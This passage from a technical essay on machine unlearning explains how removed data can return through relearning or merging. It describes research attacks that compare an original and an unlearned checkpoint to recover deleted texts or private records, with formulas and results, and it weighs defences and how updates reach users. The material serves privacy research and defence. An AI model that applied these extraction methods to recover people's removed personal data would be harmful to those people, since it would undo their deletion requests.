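For an unlearned checkpoint, E should measure error on the skills the developer meant to keep. Error on the forget set is supposed to differ between the two checkpoints, and the curve in the toy example shows how it changes from one to the other.

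Barriers arise partly because a network's internal units have no fixed order. One model might use its fifth unit for dates and its ninth for names, while a separately trained model might do the reverse. Both models work, but averaging them produces two units that each respond weakly to dates and names. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, 2025) describes a way to correct for these and subtler rearrangements before averaging. Using this method, Theus found paths with little or no barrier between separately trained copies of GPT-2, an early language model.

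An approximately unlearned checkpoint mostly avoids the problem because it starts from the original weights and its units keep their positions. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) found that image generators stayed close to their original weights when each concept was unlearned separately. The researchers then merged the resulting versions to combine the deletions. Zhang and colleagues similarly merged three versions of CLIP, one with ships unlearned, one with airplanes and one with cats. The merged model recognised no more than 6 per cent of the pictures in any of the three classes. Merging can therefore preserve removals as well as reverse them, and preserving them is useful to a developer who receives deletion requests one at a time.

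### Distance from the original

An unlearning method that changes the model very little appears to make both merging and relearning easy. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) studied this in image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch, so each unlearned model could be compared with one retrained without the forget set. In the main experiment, the forget set was 500 unusual pictures of airplanes from CIFAR-10. Typical airplanes would have made a poor test because even a model retrained without those pictures recognises them, as with the circles in Triantafillou and colleagues' illustration.

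After unlearning, accuracy on the 500 pictures was around 50 per cent, roughly the same as for a model retrained without them. The researchers then trained the unlearned models a little further on the retain set alone. For several methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100 per cent, although the models had not seen those pictures again. The retrained model stayed at about 50 per cent, so the unlearned models had evidently kept information about the forgotten pictures.

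Two properties of the weights predicted which methods would relapse. One was the L2 distance between the original and the unlearned checkpoint, which is the length of the difference vector:

distance = √(sum of the squared differences over all parameters).

Two properties helped predict whether unlearned knowledge would return. The first was how far the weights had moved from the original, and the knowledge returned with methods that moved them only a short way. The second was linear mode connectivity, which means that loss does not rise along the straight line between two models' weights. SCRUB, one of the fragile methods, left no such barrier between its model and the original, while the retrained model and those from some of the sturdier methods had one. Distance was the more reliable predictor. A method that Siddiqui and colleagues designed to raise a barrier did so, but it left the weights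 fairly close to the original and resisted relearning less well than methods that increased the distance directly.

The simplest of their successful methods adds random noise to every weight and then trains the model on the retain set until it works again. The methods that best resisted relearning also had the lowest accuracy on new images, so the developer gives up some general skill to move the weights further from the original. When the original is public, this resistance only stops people who don't have a copy. But a loss barrier between the two checkpoints also makes mixtures of them work poorly, and probably makes it harder to transfer later improvements back to the original.

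In language models, the distance that unlearning moves the weights does not reliably predict how much the model will relearn. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested relearning in versions of Llama 3.2 that had unlearned the fictional authors in TOFU. Across 30 unlearned checkpoints, the rank correlation between distance and relearning was −0.36, where −1 would mean that greater distance always went with less relearning. Among checkpoints of the larger, 3-billion-parameter model, it was only −0.17. One method that deletes parts of the network moved the larger model's weights more than 100 times as far as a common training method did, yet the model regained about twice as much of the removed text.

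Chen and colleagues think that which weights move matters more than how far they move. Some weights are active mainly when the model handles the removed material. Further training on other text barely changes them, so a change made there tends to last. A score based on this idea correlated with relearning at −0.78. Random damage can move the weights a long way and just break the model, so a developer can't take a long difference vector as proof of lasting removal, at least in a language model.

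### Moving improvements to an older model

The sum "original + d" has a close parallel in ordinary model development. A company that updates a base model normally has to repeat the training that teaches the model to follow instructions. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tried to skip that step by computing how the training changed one version's weights and adding that change to another version. They call transferring the change from a newer version to an older one "backporting."

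Researchers subtracted the weights of the base Llama 3.1 8B from those of its instruction-following version and added the difference to the older Llama 3.0 8B, with no further training. The older model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, rose from 55.6 to 82.8 per cent, slightly above the 81.1 per cent of Llama 3.0's own instruction-following version. On a test of following instructions, it rose from 34.5 to 76.6 per cent. On difficult science questions, it rose only from 22.3 to 25.9 per cent, below the 31.5 per cent of Llama 3.0's own instruction-following version.

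Lin and colleagues also tested the limits of the method on five pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. They gave each checkpoint the same maths training, then transferred the resulting weight changes between them. The transfer worked well between the last two checkpoints. The final checkpoint's change raised its predecessor's GSM8K score from 64.5 to 72.9 per cent, compared with 75.7 per cent when that predecessor was trained directly. The same change did not help the earliest checkpoint, which went from 13.2 to 11.9 per cent, although direct training brought it to 45.1. The earliest checkpoint's change lowered the final checkpoint's score from 65.5 to 19.6 per cent. Lin and colleagues conclude that the method works best between checkpoints that are close together and linearly connected, and that the receiving model must also be capable enough to benefit from the change.

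A lightly unlearned model is close to its original in this sense, and the original is normally a capable model, so the transfer would probably work between them, at least while d is a modest round of further training. However, none of these experiments involved unlearning, and there appears to be no published test of whether the resulting model has both the removed knowledge and the later improvements.

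### When merging fails

Interpolation requires two checkpoints of the same shape. If the successor has more or wider layers than the original, their parameters can't be averaged one by one. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025), which is about carrying fine-tuning over to new base models, suggests removing layers from the larger model or repeating the last block of the smaller one until the layer counts match. These are workarounds for moving a fine-tuning update, and they are much more complicated than simple subtraction.

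Separate pretraining is the more common obstacle. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports that independently pretrained models often end up in different regions of weight space with a loss barrier between them. But it found a low barrier for Pythia models, even at 6.9 billion parameters, and a much higher one for OLMo-7B. It suggests that training data, starting values and the details of training all affect the barrier.

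Full retraining has an advantage over approximate unlearning because outsiders would find it hard to merge the retrained checkpoint with the original or to transfer its later improvements to the original. Siddiqui and colleagues found a high barrier between the original and retrained models, even though both started from the same initial weights. Replaying only the last part of the training run would probably give less protection, because the resulting model would share most of its training history with the original.

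Merges can also fail between models with the same origin. In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) tested 22 combinations of specialist models, each built from a common base. In the five destructive cases that their method flagged, plain averaging left the merged model at least 14.4 points below the base or broke it entirely. They could predict these failures from how strongly the specialists' weight changes interfered with one another. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) had found almost no link between collapse and measures of conflict in the weights, but a strong link with how differently the models represent their tasks internally. The two studies use different measures, and neither tested an original model with its unlearned version, so it is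 hard to say which would better predict whether that merge fails.

Lee and colleagues also offer a repair that averages the changes and then shrinks them, most strongly in the layers with the most interference. It brought the five failed merges back to about the level of the base model. Someone trying to improve an original checkpoint would gain little from that, because they already had a working original. They could still train the original for the skills they want, but that takes far more data and computing power than subtracting one file from another.

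## What the two checkpoints reveal when compared

Comparing the two checkpoints can reveal what the developer removed, whereas someone who merges them already knows what they want to recover. The original holds traces of a vast number of documents, and nothing in the file singles out the private record. Once the developer publishes a version without that record, the two models differ most where the record influenced the original. The unlearned checkpoint can therefore expose the removed data more than the original did alone.

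*Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that statistical databases have a similar weakness. If a firm publishes its total wage bill before and after one employee leaves, subtracting one total from the other gives that employee's salary, even though neither total reveals anyone's pay on its own. Comparing two model checkpoints is less exact, because training mixes the effects of many documents and adds some randomness.

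The easiest thing to learn from the two models is whether the developer removed a particular text. This is a form of membership inference, which means working out whether a given item was in the training data. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (Du, Wang et al., 2024) does it by comparing the two models' errors on the text. Suppose the original model has an error of 1.5 on a removed text and 3.1 on a similar text from outside its training data, while the unlearned model has an error of 3.2 on both. The unlearned model alone can't show which text the developer removed, but the jump from 1.5 to 3.2 does. More thorough unlearning doesn't prevent this, because successful unlearning produces that jump. However, the test only helps someone who already has the text and wants to check a guess.

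### Steering with both models

An attacker can recover a text they don't have by using both models to generate it. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, showed that this works even after exact unlearning.

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability. Call these probabilities p_before in the original and p_after in the unlearned model. The attacker wants a third set, q, which would follow the removed text closely. Wu and colleagues assume that training on the forget set moved the model a fraction λ of the way from p_after to q. On a logarithmic scale, and leaving out a constant,

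log p_before = (1 − λ) log p_after + λ log q.

Solving for q, with w = 1/λ, gives the attack:

log q = log p_after + w (log p_before − log p_after).

This is like interpolating between the two models' weights, but it uses their outputs instead. At w = 0 the rule gives the unlearned model's output, and at w = 1 it gives the original's. Above 1 it extrapolates past the original, which exaggerates whatever the forget set contributed.

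With w = 2, each token's score is p_before² / p_after. Take a point in the private record where the original slightly prefers a wrong word:

| Next word | Probability before | Probability after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true word | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.8 |
| A rival | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

The original model alone would produce the rival word, and one wrong word can lead to errors in the rest of the passage. Comparing both models ranks the true word well above the rival because unlearning lowered the true word's probability so much.

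The rule's flaw is that a nonsense token can also score well. One whose probability fell from one in a million to one in ten trillion after unlearning would score 10, higher than the true word. Wu and colleagues discard every token whose probability in the original model is below a small fraction γ of the most likely token's. With their usual setting of γ = 0.00001, the cut-off in this example is 3.5 in a million, which excludes the nonsense token.

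They tested the attack on Microsoft's Phi-1.5 and Meta's Llama2-7B. They fine-tuned each model on a collection of texts, then started again from the pretrained model and left out 10 per cent of the texts. For news articles from MUSE and biology papers from the WMDP collection, the attacker had the first half of each passage. For TOFU, the attacker had the question and needed the answer. The table gives the percentage of removed passages that each approach completed exactly.

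| Texts and model | Unlearned model alone | Original alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| MUSE, Llama2-7B | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| TOFU, Llama2-7B | 1.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| WMDP, Phi-1.5 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
| WMDP, Llama2-7B | 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

The unlearned model would pass almost any recitation test, and for the fine-tuning data the unlearning is exact. But exact unlearning does not limit what someone can learn from the unlearned model and the original together. For Phi-1.5 on MUSE, publishing an exactly unlearned model would more than double the number of removed passages an attacker could complete.

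Wu and colleagues also made up 1,000 patient records in the format doctors use for clinical notes, and removed 100 of them. The attacker knew details such as a patient's name, date of birth and date of visit. The attacker recovered 14 of the 100 records in full using the original model alone, 21 using both models together, and none using the unlearned model alone.

These results probably overstate the risk to an ordinary web page in a large model's training data. The researchers fine-tuned the models on the texts two or three times, and 11 times for the patient records, so the texts left a much stronger trace than a page that occurs once among billions. Both versions also started from the same pretrained weights. If a developer retrained the whole model from scratch, random differences between the runs would make the comparison less clear. The best value of w also varied with the model and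 the amount of training. The researchers could choose it by checking results against the true text, but a real attacker would have to guess it or tune it on a similar model.

The attack also adds less when the original model has memorised the text well. With more rounds of training, the original could complete more passages unaided, and the gain from the second model shrank. That gain would be close to zero for the Harry Potter novel in Llama 3.1 70B. Comparing the two models adds most for text that the original has only partly memorised, which could well include a private person's record.

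Hiding a removal inside a larger update gave little protection when Wu and colleagues tested it on Phi-1.5. They retrained the model with added unrelated material, up to ten times the size of the forget set, and extraction fell only slightly. Adding random noise to the training updates worked better. High levels of noise reduced extraction to roughly the level possible with the original model alone, but they also left the retrained model barely better on the retain set than it had been before fine-tuning.

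### Reading the removed example from the weights

Wu and colleagues' attack uses only the models' outputs, so it also works against a hosted model if the attacker saved enough of the old outputs. With open weights, an attacker can also examine the difference vector, which often reveals more than the outputs do after approximate unlearning.

The reason lies in how training works. For each example, the training software computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows how the error on that example would change if the parameter rose slightly. Ordinary training moves the weights against the gradient to reduce the error. The simplest approximate unlearning moves them along it:

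unlearned = original + η × g,

where g is the gradient of the forgotten example and η is the size of the step. The difference vector is therefore the forgotten example's gradient multiplied by −η. An attacker can start with a random image, compute its gradient on the original model, and keep adjusting the image until its gradient lines up with the one in the difference.

Hu and colleagues were the first to reconstruct unlearned pictures by comparing the two checkpoints. When they unlearned one picture with a single step, the object was usually recognisable in the reconstruction. When they retrained the model instead, it usually wasn't, because the randomness of the new run obscured the gradient. They got recognisable pictures from some retrained models, but only when the training set was tiny, for example eight images. Unlearning many pictures at once also made recovery harder. With 128,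 they could still make out some of the objects, but not reliably.

They also found that the models' outputs alone can reveal which class the developer removed images from. For each of ten classes, they made ten probe images that the original model classified with great confidence, then looked for the class whose confidence fell most in the unlearned model. When half of one class was missing, this identified the class in all ten trials after approximate unlearning and in seven of ten after retraining. When only a tenth was missing, about five images, it succeeded in nine trials after approximate unlearning and three after retraining.

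Most current methods take many steps and train on the retain set along the way, so the change in the weights is roughly

η × (α × g_forget − g_retain),

where α sets the strength of the unlearning. The retain set's gradient gets in the attacker's way. Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025), in *WARP*, found a way to filter it out. The retain set's gradients should look much the same in both models, while the forgotten example's gradient should be prominent only in the original. They computed gradients for 100 training images on each model, removed from the difference the directions that were still prominent after unlearning, and kept those that had been prominent before.

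They tested the filter on ResNet-18, an image classifier, using ImageNet photographs and a common unlearning method called NegGrad+. The filter raised the average quality of the reconstructions from 8.28 to 10.74 decibels on a standard scale. That is still poor, since a typical pixel is off by about 30 per cent of the full brightness range. The attack can recover features of a photograph, but not a close copy. The attacker also knew the photograph's label and had some of the training images.

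Small errors matter more in text, but text is made from a limited set of tokens, which an attacker can search through. Du and colleagues used the difference between two language models' weights to reconstruct removed texts, with more than 80 per cent accuracy in their best results.

*TRACE* (2026) went further and recovered whole passages without knowing how they began. Its method starts with the embedding table, the part of a language model that holds one row of numbers for each token. Approximate unlearning changed the rows for tokens that occurred in the texts it used and left others unchanged. Subtracting one checkpoint's table from the other's therefore gave a shortlist of tokens that occurred in those texts.

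The attacker then builds sentences from the shortlist, one token at a time, and keeps the most promising ones. The score uses perplexity, which is low when a model gives a text high probability:

score = (perplexity after − perplexity before) / (perplexity before)^A.

The exponent A grows slowly with the length of the text, so odd wording lowers the score of a full paragraph much more than that of a short opening. Taking A = 1 for simplicity, a removed sentence whose perplexity rises from 5 to 500 scores 99, an ordinary sentence that rises from 5 to 6 scores 0.2, and gibberish that rises from 10,000 to 20,000 scores 1. To avoid finding the same passage repeatedly, the search first collects a wide range of openings and then completes each one.

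Across six approximate unlearning methods, this attack recovered between 92.5 and 96.25 per cent of the removed TOFU samples in full from Llama2-13B, and between 67.5 and 78.75 per cent from the much smaller TinyLlama. These rates are high for an attacker who starts with only the two checkpoints, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers had fine-tuned the models on the target texts, and they set the breadth of the search according to how many samples the developer had unlearned at a time, which an outsider would have to estimate. The shortlist also depends on most rows staying the same. Retraining from scratch, or a long round of further training on varied text, would change nearly all of them.

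When Wu and colleagues tried their attack on approximate methods, using Phi-1.5 and TOFU, it helped less than it had after exact unlearning. The original model alone completed 7 per cent of the answers. Adding the unlearned model raised this to 12 per cent after retraining, but only to between 7.3 and 9 per cent after six approximate methods, because those methods had damaged the model's other abilities and this obscured the signal in its outputs. Comparing the weights gives the opposite pattern, since an update that takes little compute leaves a clean trace, while retraining covers it with random changes. A developer therefore can't avoid both attacks just by choosing between exact and approximate unlearning.

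### Hiding the difference

WARP is mainly a defence, and it works because models with very different weights can produce the same outputs. In many networks, a developer can double all the weights leading into a unit and halve those leading out of it without changing any output. If the developer makes thousands of such changes while unlearning, the difference vector fills with numbers unrelated to the forgotten data. Another version of the defence moves the weights only in directions that barely affect the model's behaviour on the retain set, using moves that shrink the forgotten examples' gradients.

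With the rescaling version, the quality of the reconstructed photographs fell from 10.74 to 7.38 decibels, below what the older attack had achieved without the filter. Maheri and colleagues tested the other version against membership inference, using ResNet-18 and six unlearning methods on CIFAR-10. They measured the attack's AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a random forgotten picture above a random picture from outside the training set, with guessing giving 0.5. With both sets of weights, the attack scored between 0.642 and 0.938 before the defence and 0.533 to 0.907 after it.

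Maheri and colleagues report that the defence cut the attacker's advantage over guessing by 92 per cent for the unlearning method where it helped most. Their AUC figures imply a cut of about 79 per cent for that method and only 7 to 24 per cent for the other five. BadTeacher, which leaked the most, still leaked nearly as much with the defence as without it. The defence lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point, which compares well with adding noise.

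An attacker who knows about the defence can try to undo it. Maheri and colleagues had one attacker try to find the scaling factors along with the picture. This helped when the factors stayed close to 1, but not when they varied widely. It may be easier to divide one file by the other. If the developer has multiplied thousands of weights leading into a unit by the same factor, and unlearning has changed those weights only slightly, the division should give that factor quite accurately.

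Rescaling also does nothing against an attacker who compares outputs, because it leaves the outputs unchanged. Wu and colleagues' rule would work as well as before. Rescaling might spoil the shortlist in *TRACE* if it changed every row of the embedding table, but Maheri and colleagues tested only image models and left language models to future work.

Simpler measures may do about as well. Hu and colleagues concluded that their three defences (noise, deleting weights and further training) all reduced accuracy too much. But in their own results, brief training on 100 additional images blurred the reconstructions to a level they considered safe, and accuracy went up. That test used a small network and a single forgotten picture. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of attacks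 and defences, and found that existing defences generally lack robustness. The protection some of them gave varied with the number of samples the attacker used.

No defence of this kind can stop an attacker from extracting the removed data from the original model. At best, it limits the attacker to what they could get from the original alone, which for Phi-1.5 on MUSE means completing about 10 per cent of the passages instead of 22 per cent. This could determine whether anyone can recover the rest of a record that the original reproduces only in part, but it doesn't help with text that the original already reproduces fluently. The developer also has to apply the defence before releasing the unlearned checkpoint, since neither checkpoint can be recalled once it is public.

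### The assumption that the old model disappears

Some researchers consider these attacks unrealistic because they require both models. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a company normally has to overwrite the old model immediately to comply with the law, so attackers rarely get both versions. The paper therefore studies what an attacker can infer from the unlearned model alone, and shows that this model can be enough to identify which class of images the developer removed.

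This is a reasonable starting assumption for a hosted model, although companies often keep old versions for audits or in case an update goes wrong. Papers that assume access to both models usually have to explain how the attacker gets it. In Hu and colleagues' paper, the attacker is the company that hosts the model for its developer, while in Du and colleagues' it may be a business partner with its own copy of the weights.

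When a developer releases an unlearned version of an open-weight model, everyone who downloaded the original becomes a possible attacker, because they can now get both models. This makes a large part of the literature directly relevant. Qian and colleagues classify published attacks by the models they require, and they find that every attack that reconstructs removed data, or tests whether a particular item was among it, needs both the original and the unlearned model. A developer who tests only the unlearned checkpoint before release will miss all of these attacks.

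The comparison can also expose people whose data the developer kept. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) trained an attack that uses the outputs of both models to sort examples into removed, retained and never used. On a collection of small photographs, it sorted about 96 per cent correctly when the unlearning method was SISA, which retrains only the affected part of a model. It identified retained examples better than attacks that used only one of the models. Earlier research they cite offers a partial explanation, which is that removing the most exposed examples can make the next most exposed ones easier to detect. One person's deletion request could therefore reduce the privacy of others whose data remains in the model.

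### Whether to publish the update

Of the three running examples, the private record is most at risk from a comparison. It is short and unavailable elsewhere, and an attacker may well know the name and date of birth it begins with. A stalker who has only the original model must already suspect that it contains the person's address, but someone who compares two releases out of curiosity could find the address without looking for anyone in particular. Even the fact that a record was removed can be sensitive, for instance if it shows that a person's record came from a psychiatric clinic.

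The comparison hardly matters for the novel, because the original model already reproduces the book and anyone can buy a copy. At most, it would reveal which titles the developer removed, and a lawsuit may have already made those public.

An attacker seeking hazardous knowledge can query the original model directly, so reconstructing a few documents adds little. But the comparison could show which topics the developer considered most dangerous, even if the public notice was deliberately vague. It could also expose new material. To unlearn a whole field, a developer may build a forget set from examples that were never in the training data, perhaps with help from specialists. Approximate unlearning would then leave traces of those examples in the difference vector, and the update could leak material that the original never contained. Using only published documents in the forget set would avoid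 this problem.

These results do not make a general case against publishing an unlearned checkpoint. In the test with patient records, an attacker could extract 14 records from the original model, none from the unlearned model and 21 by comparing the two. Suppose that, once the update is published, everyone trying to extract records either uses only the new model or compares both. The total number they extract then falls if fewer than two-thirds make the comparison. Most users, including a colleague who types a name into a chatbot, will never do so.

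This count weights all attackers equally, though those who compare two models are probably more dangerous than average. It also obscures the harm the update did to the seven patients whose records were exposed only when both models were available. A developer may still have a legal duty to pass a removal on to people who hold the old file, and leaving the record in the version that everyone uses would usually be worse.

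The developer can at least avoid publishing a version that differs from the last one by a single person's data. Handling several requests together makes it harder to reconstruct any one of them from the weights, although in Wu and colleagues' tests the size of the forget set made little difference to an attacker who knew how a passage began. Further training before release should also help, because it changes many weights for unrelated reasons. Both delay the release, and until then the current version can still reveal the record. If the developer also runs a hosted service, it can immediately filter the person's details out of the answers there, which gives outsiders no second file to compare.

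## What a changed default version achieves

Most people never pick a checkpoint. They use the default version, which the developer, a hosting company, an app maker or a website's programmer has usually chosen for them. Publishing an unlearned checkpoint doesn't put it into anyone's software, so the good it does depends largely on how many of these defaults change.

Defaults matter most for accidental exposure, where a user comes across X without looking for it. Examples include the colleague who asked for a job title and got a medical history, and the student who unknowingly published a novelist's sentences. A chatbot might also repeat a false accusation from a newspaper article that the paper has since retracted. A new default does little to prevent deliberate exposure when the original is still easy to find, because the user wants X and will make some effort to get it.

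### Counting the incidents that remain

Suppose people use a model a million times a day, and one use in 1,000 accidentally produces material that the developer wants to remove, causing 1,000 incidents a day. The developer then releases an unlearned version that produces such material only once in 100,000 uses, and 70 per cent of use moves to it. The 300,000 uses of the old version still cause 300 incidents a day, and the 700,000 uses of the new one cause 7, for a total of 307. The new version prevents almost 700 incidents a day, although it does not stop anyone who is determined to get the material.

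With N uses a day, a share s that moves, and incident rates r_old and r_new,

incidents = N × [(1 − s) × r_old + s × r_new].

| Share of use that moves | Incidents a day |
|---|---|
| 10% | 901 |
| 50% | 505 |
| 70% | 307 |
| 90% | 109 |
| 99% | 20 |
| 100% | 10 |

Nearly all the remaining incidents come from continued use of the original version. When 70 per cent of use has moved to the changed version, a perfect removal would prevent only 7 more incidents a day, while moving one more percentage point of use would prevent about 10. More thorough removal can therefore lead to more incidents if it damages the model enough that less use moves. If a gentler method left one incident in 10,000 uses but kept the model good enough for 90 per cent of use to move, 190 incidents a day would remain instead of 307.

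How quickly people move also matters. If the share rose steadily from zero to 70 per cent over 100 days, about 65,000 incidents would occur in that time, compared with about 31,000 if it reached 70 per cent on the first day.

The formula assumes that the uses that move to the changed version are typical, which may be wrong. If the 30 per cent that stay with the original come from tools for looking people up, and these caused 900 of the original 1,000 incidents, then 907 would remain. The total is also a poor guide to the harm any one person suffers. If 70 per cent of uses move, a private record that used to surface once a month would still surface about once every three months, and a single appearance in front of the wrong colleague may do most of the harm.

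### Who sets the default

The developer controls its own download page. If it uploads the unlearned weights to the model's existing Hugging Face page, anyone who downloads the model by name gets them by default. Hugging Face keeps earlier versions of the files, so users can still request the original unless the developer also deletes it from the page's history. If the developer instead creates a new page with a new name, the old page continues to serve the original.

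Many developers also keep a second page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and the two pages can get out of sync. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models and their upstream GitHub repository* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025) compared activity on the two sites for 325 families of language models. Changes on GitHub took 15.82 days on average to show up on Hugging Face, and some never did. Many of these changes concerned code or documentation, so the average is only a rough guide to how long new weights would take.

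A programmer usually loads a model with one line of code that gives its name. Unless that line also pins the model to a particular revision, the program gets whatever version the model's page currently offers. In *Software Dependencies 2.0*, Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) examined 401 open-source projects that rely on pretrained models and found that only 47 (12 per cent) specified a version. Most of the others would get replacement weights the next time they downloaded the model, although a program that keeps a local copy may not download it again for a long time. Pinning is normally good practice because it protects a program from changes its programmer hasn't tested, but here it would keep some of the most careful programmers on the original weights.

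The provider of a hosted service chooses which version of a model to run. Bengio and colleagues point out that the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that users will adopt its updates. A popular model has many providers, and each decides separately. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied hosted open-weight models in late 2025 using data from AI Ping, a service that measures and routes requests. Of the 29 providers it listed, 23 offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. Services that advertise the same model can behave differently, and a customer can't easily tell which checkpoint a service is running. A provider could therefore switch to the unlearned version without its customers having to do anything, or keep the original without their knowing.

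People who run models on their own computers often get them from a menu in an app. These files are often compressed copies, which need less memory, and many are made by people other than the model's developer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that three groups that repackage other developers' models accounted for more than 22 per cent of Hugging Face downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. A compressed copy is a separate file, so it stays the same when the developer updates the original page. Users who rely on these copies get the new version only after someone compresses it and the app offers it.

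Even a model that isn't especially famous can have many copies. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced 146 models back to IBM's Granite 3.1. Eighteen came directly from the base model, 13 as compressed copies and five as fine-tuned versions. The rest descended from two of the fine-tuned versions, in a tree that spanned five generations. If IBM removed something from the base model, a maker several generations down might have to wait for the makers in between to rebuild their versions first.

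### How often software changes its models

Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, tracked how 323 open-source projects changed the models they depend on over 4,988 releases. They compared consecutive releases from each project's first use of a model onward, which gave 2,814 transitions. Projects changed a model in 406 of these (14 per cent) and an ordinary software library in 1,073 (38 per cent).

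When projects did change which models they used, about 89 per cent of the changes added a model, 8 per cent removed one, and only 3 per cent replaced one model with another. A project might add a new model for another language and keep the old one for everything else. A project that regularly adopts new models can therefore keep using an old one for years.

The comparison with libraries probably makes model changes look rarer than they are. Banyongrakkul and colleagues could not detect new weights under an unchanged name, but their count of library changes included version updates, which made up 39 per cent of the total. Their method could also miss models named only in a settings file. The model that projects added most often was BERT, an older and fairly small language model that programmers may have less reason to replace than a chatbot.

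Nobody seems to have measured how an unlearned version spreads, but these figures allow a rough inference. If the developer publishes it under a new name, each project has to replace one model with another. Projects did this in 25 of the 2,814 transitions. At that rate, the chance that a project with monthly releases would replace a model within a year is

1 − (1 − 25/2,814)^12 ≈ 0.10.

If 10 per cent of use moved to the new weights, 901 of the 1,000 daily incidents in the earlier example would remain after a year. If the developer instead put the new weights under the old name, and 88 per cent of use came from programs that don't pin a version and download the model again, 129 incidents would remain.

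Both estimates are crude. They count a project with a million users the same as one with ten, and a warning about a privacy problem could prompt projects to replace the model faster than usual. Programs that keep local copies would make the second estimate too optimistic. Still, the gap between the estimates is wide enough that, for accidental exposure, the name under which the unlearned version is published could matter more than which of two good unlearning methods is used.

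### Old and new versions in use

Download counts show that a newer version often fails to displace an older one. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, give total Hugging Face downloads up to 23 May 2026, including these pairs:

| Older version | Downloads | Newer version | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 58.7 million | v0.3 | 31.3 million |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.8 million | R1-0528 | 8.8 million |
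| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.5 million | V3-0324 | 5.2 million |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 42 million | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 152.4 million |

Older versions have had more time to collect downloads, which explains only part of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 averaged roughly 1.6 million downloads a month over about 16 months, while R1-0528 averaged roughly 0.7 million over about 12. The initial rush to download R1 presumably accounts for some of that gap. But a successor can get far more downloads than the original. Llama 3.1 came out three months after Llama 3 and has had more than three times as many.

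Downloads are a poor measure of use, however. A company may download a model once and serve millions of people with it, while a testing program may download the same model every day and never use it. Longpre and colleagues found that outdated automatic software inflated the counts for models from before 2023, so the raw totals may make old versions look more popular than they are. They therefore preferred to count only downloads made within a year of a model's creation.

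Requests to hosted services are better evidence. In Li and colleagues' data, DeepSeek-V3/R1 still received the most requests in late 2025, although DeepSeek had released two newer versions. Customers also kept using Qwen2.5-72B after later Qwen models came out. Li and colleagues suggest that companies may stay with a version because they have already tested it and adjusted their prompts to suit it, but caution that a snapshot can't show how quickly customers switch versions. *State of AI* (2026) studied OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and similarly found small groups of early users who stayed with a model through later launches because they had built their systems around it.

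But hosted use can also shift quickly between models. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that the dominant models changed over the year it covered. According to Lambert and Brand, Meta's share of open-model use on OpenRouter fell from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero by August, counting only the ten most popular open models each month. Most of that use went to Chinese companies' models rather than to a newer Llama. For the person whose record was in the old model, it doesn't matter which model users move to, as long as it doesn't also contain the record.

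Meta's next release also shows that users may decline a successor. Llama 4 came out in April 2025, and Lambert and Brand found that adoption of Meta's models then levelled off. In their ranking from May 2026, no Llama 4 model was among the ten most downloaded in any size class, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was the most downloaded in its class. Lower quality may be part of the reason, but Llama 4 models were also much larger, so many people who could run the 8-billion-parameter model could not have switched. An unlearned checkpoint of the same size as the original would avoid that problem, though any loss of quality would still count against it.

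### Getting people to switch

The person who benefits most from a removal is usually someone other than the user. When a developer removes a private record from a model, the person it describes benefits, but programmers who use the model have to do extra work to switch versions. So the developer has to give them another reason to switch or make the switch automatic.

An unlearned version must at least match the original's quality, since a company probably won't use a version that fails its existing tests, and improvements would help. Among the model changes that projects explained in Banyongrakkul and colleagues' study, the most common reason was to add new functions, but most of the explained replacements were about speed, memory or cost. An unlearned checkpoint that also runs faster would therefore have a better chance of adoption than one that offers only the removal.

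The new version should also have the same size and format as the old one, so that it runs on the hardware people already have and programmers can switch without rewriting code. The developer can publish compressed copies on release day, or give the main repackaging groups early access, so that app users don't have to wait for a volunteer to make them. The new version will reach the most programs if it keeps the old name, but this can change somebody's product without warning and stop researchers from repeating an experiment. A visible note that the weights have changed would help both product owners and researchers, and it needn't say what the developer removed.

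Hosting companies can switch many users to a different version at once. In the earlier example, if a single provider with 40 per cent of all use switched to the unlearned version, incidents would fall by 396 a day. Demand is also concentrated on a few models, with five model families accounting for 87 per cent of requests in the dataset Li and colleagues published. The developer of a popular model might therefore reach most hosted users by persuading a couple of dozen companies, some of which may have a contractual duty to update.

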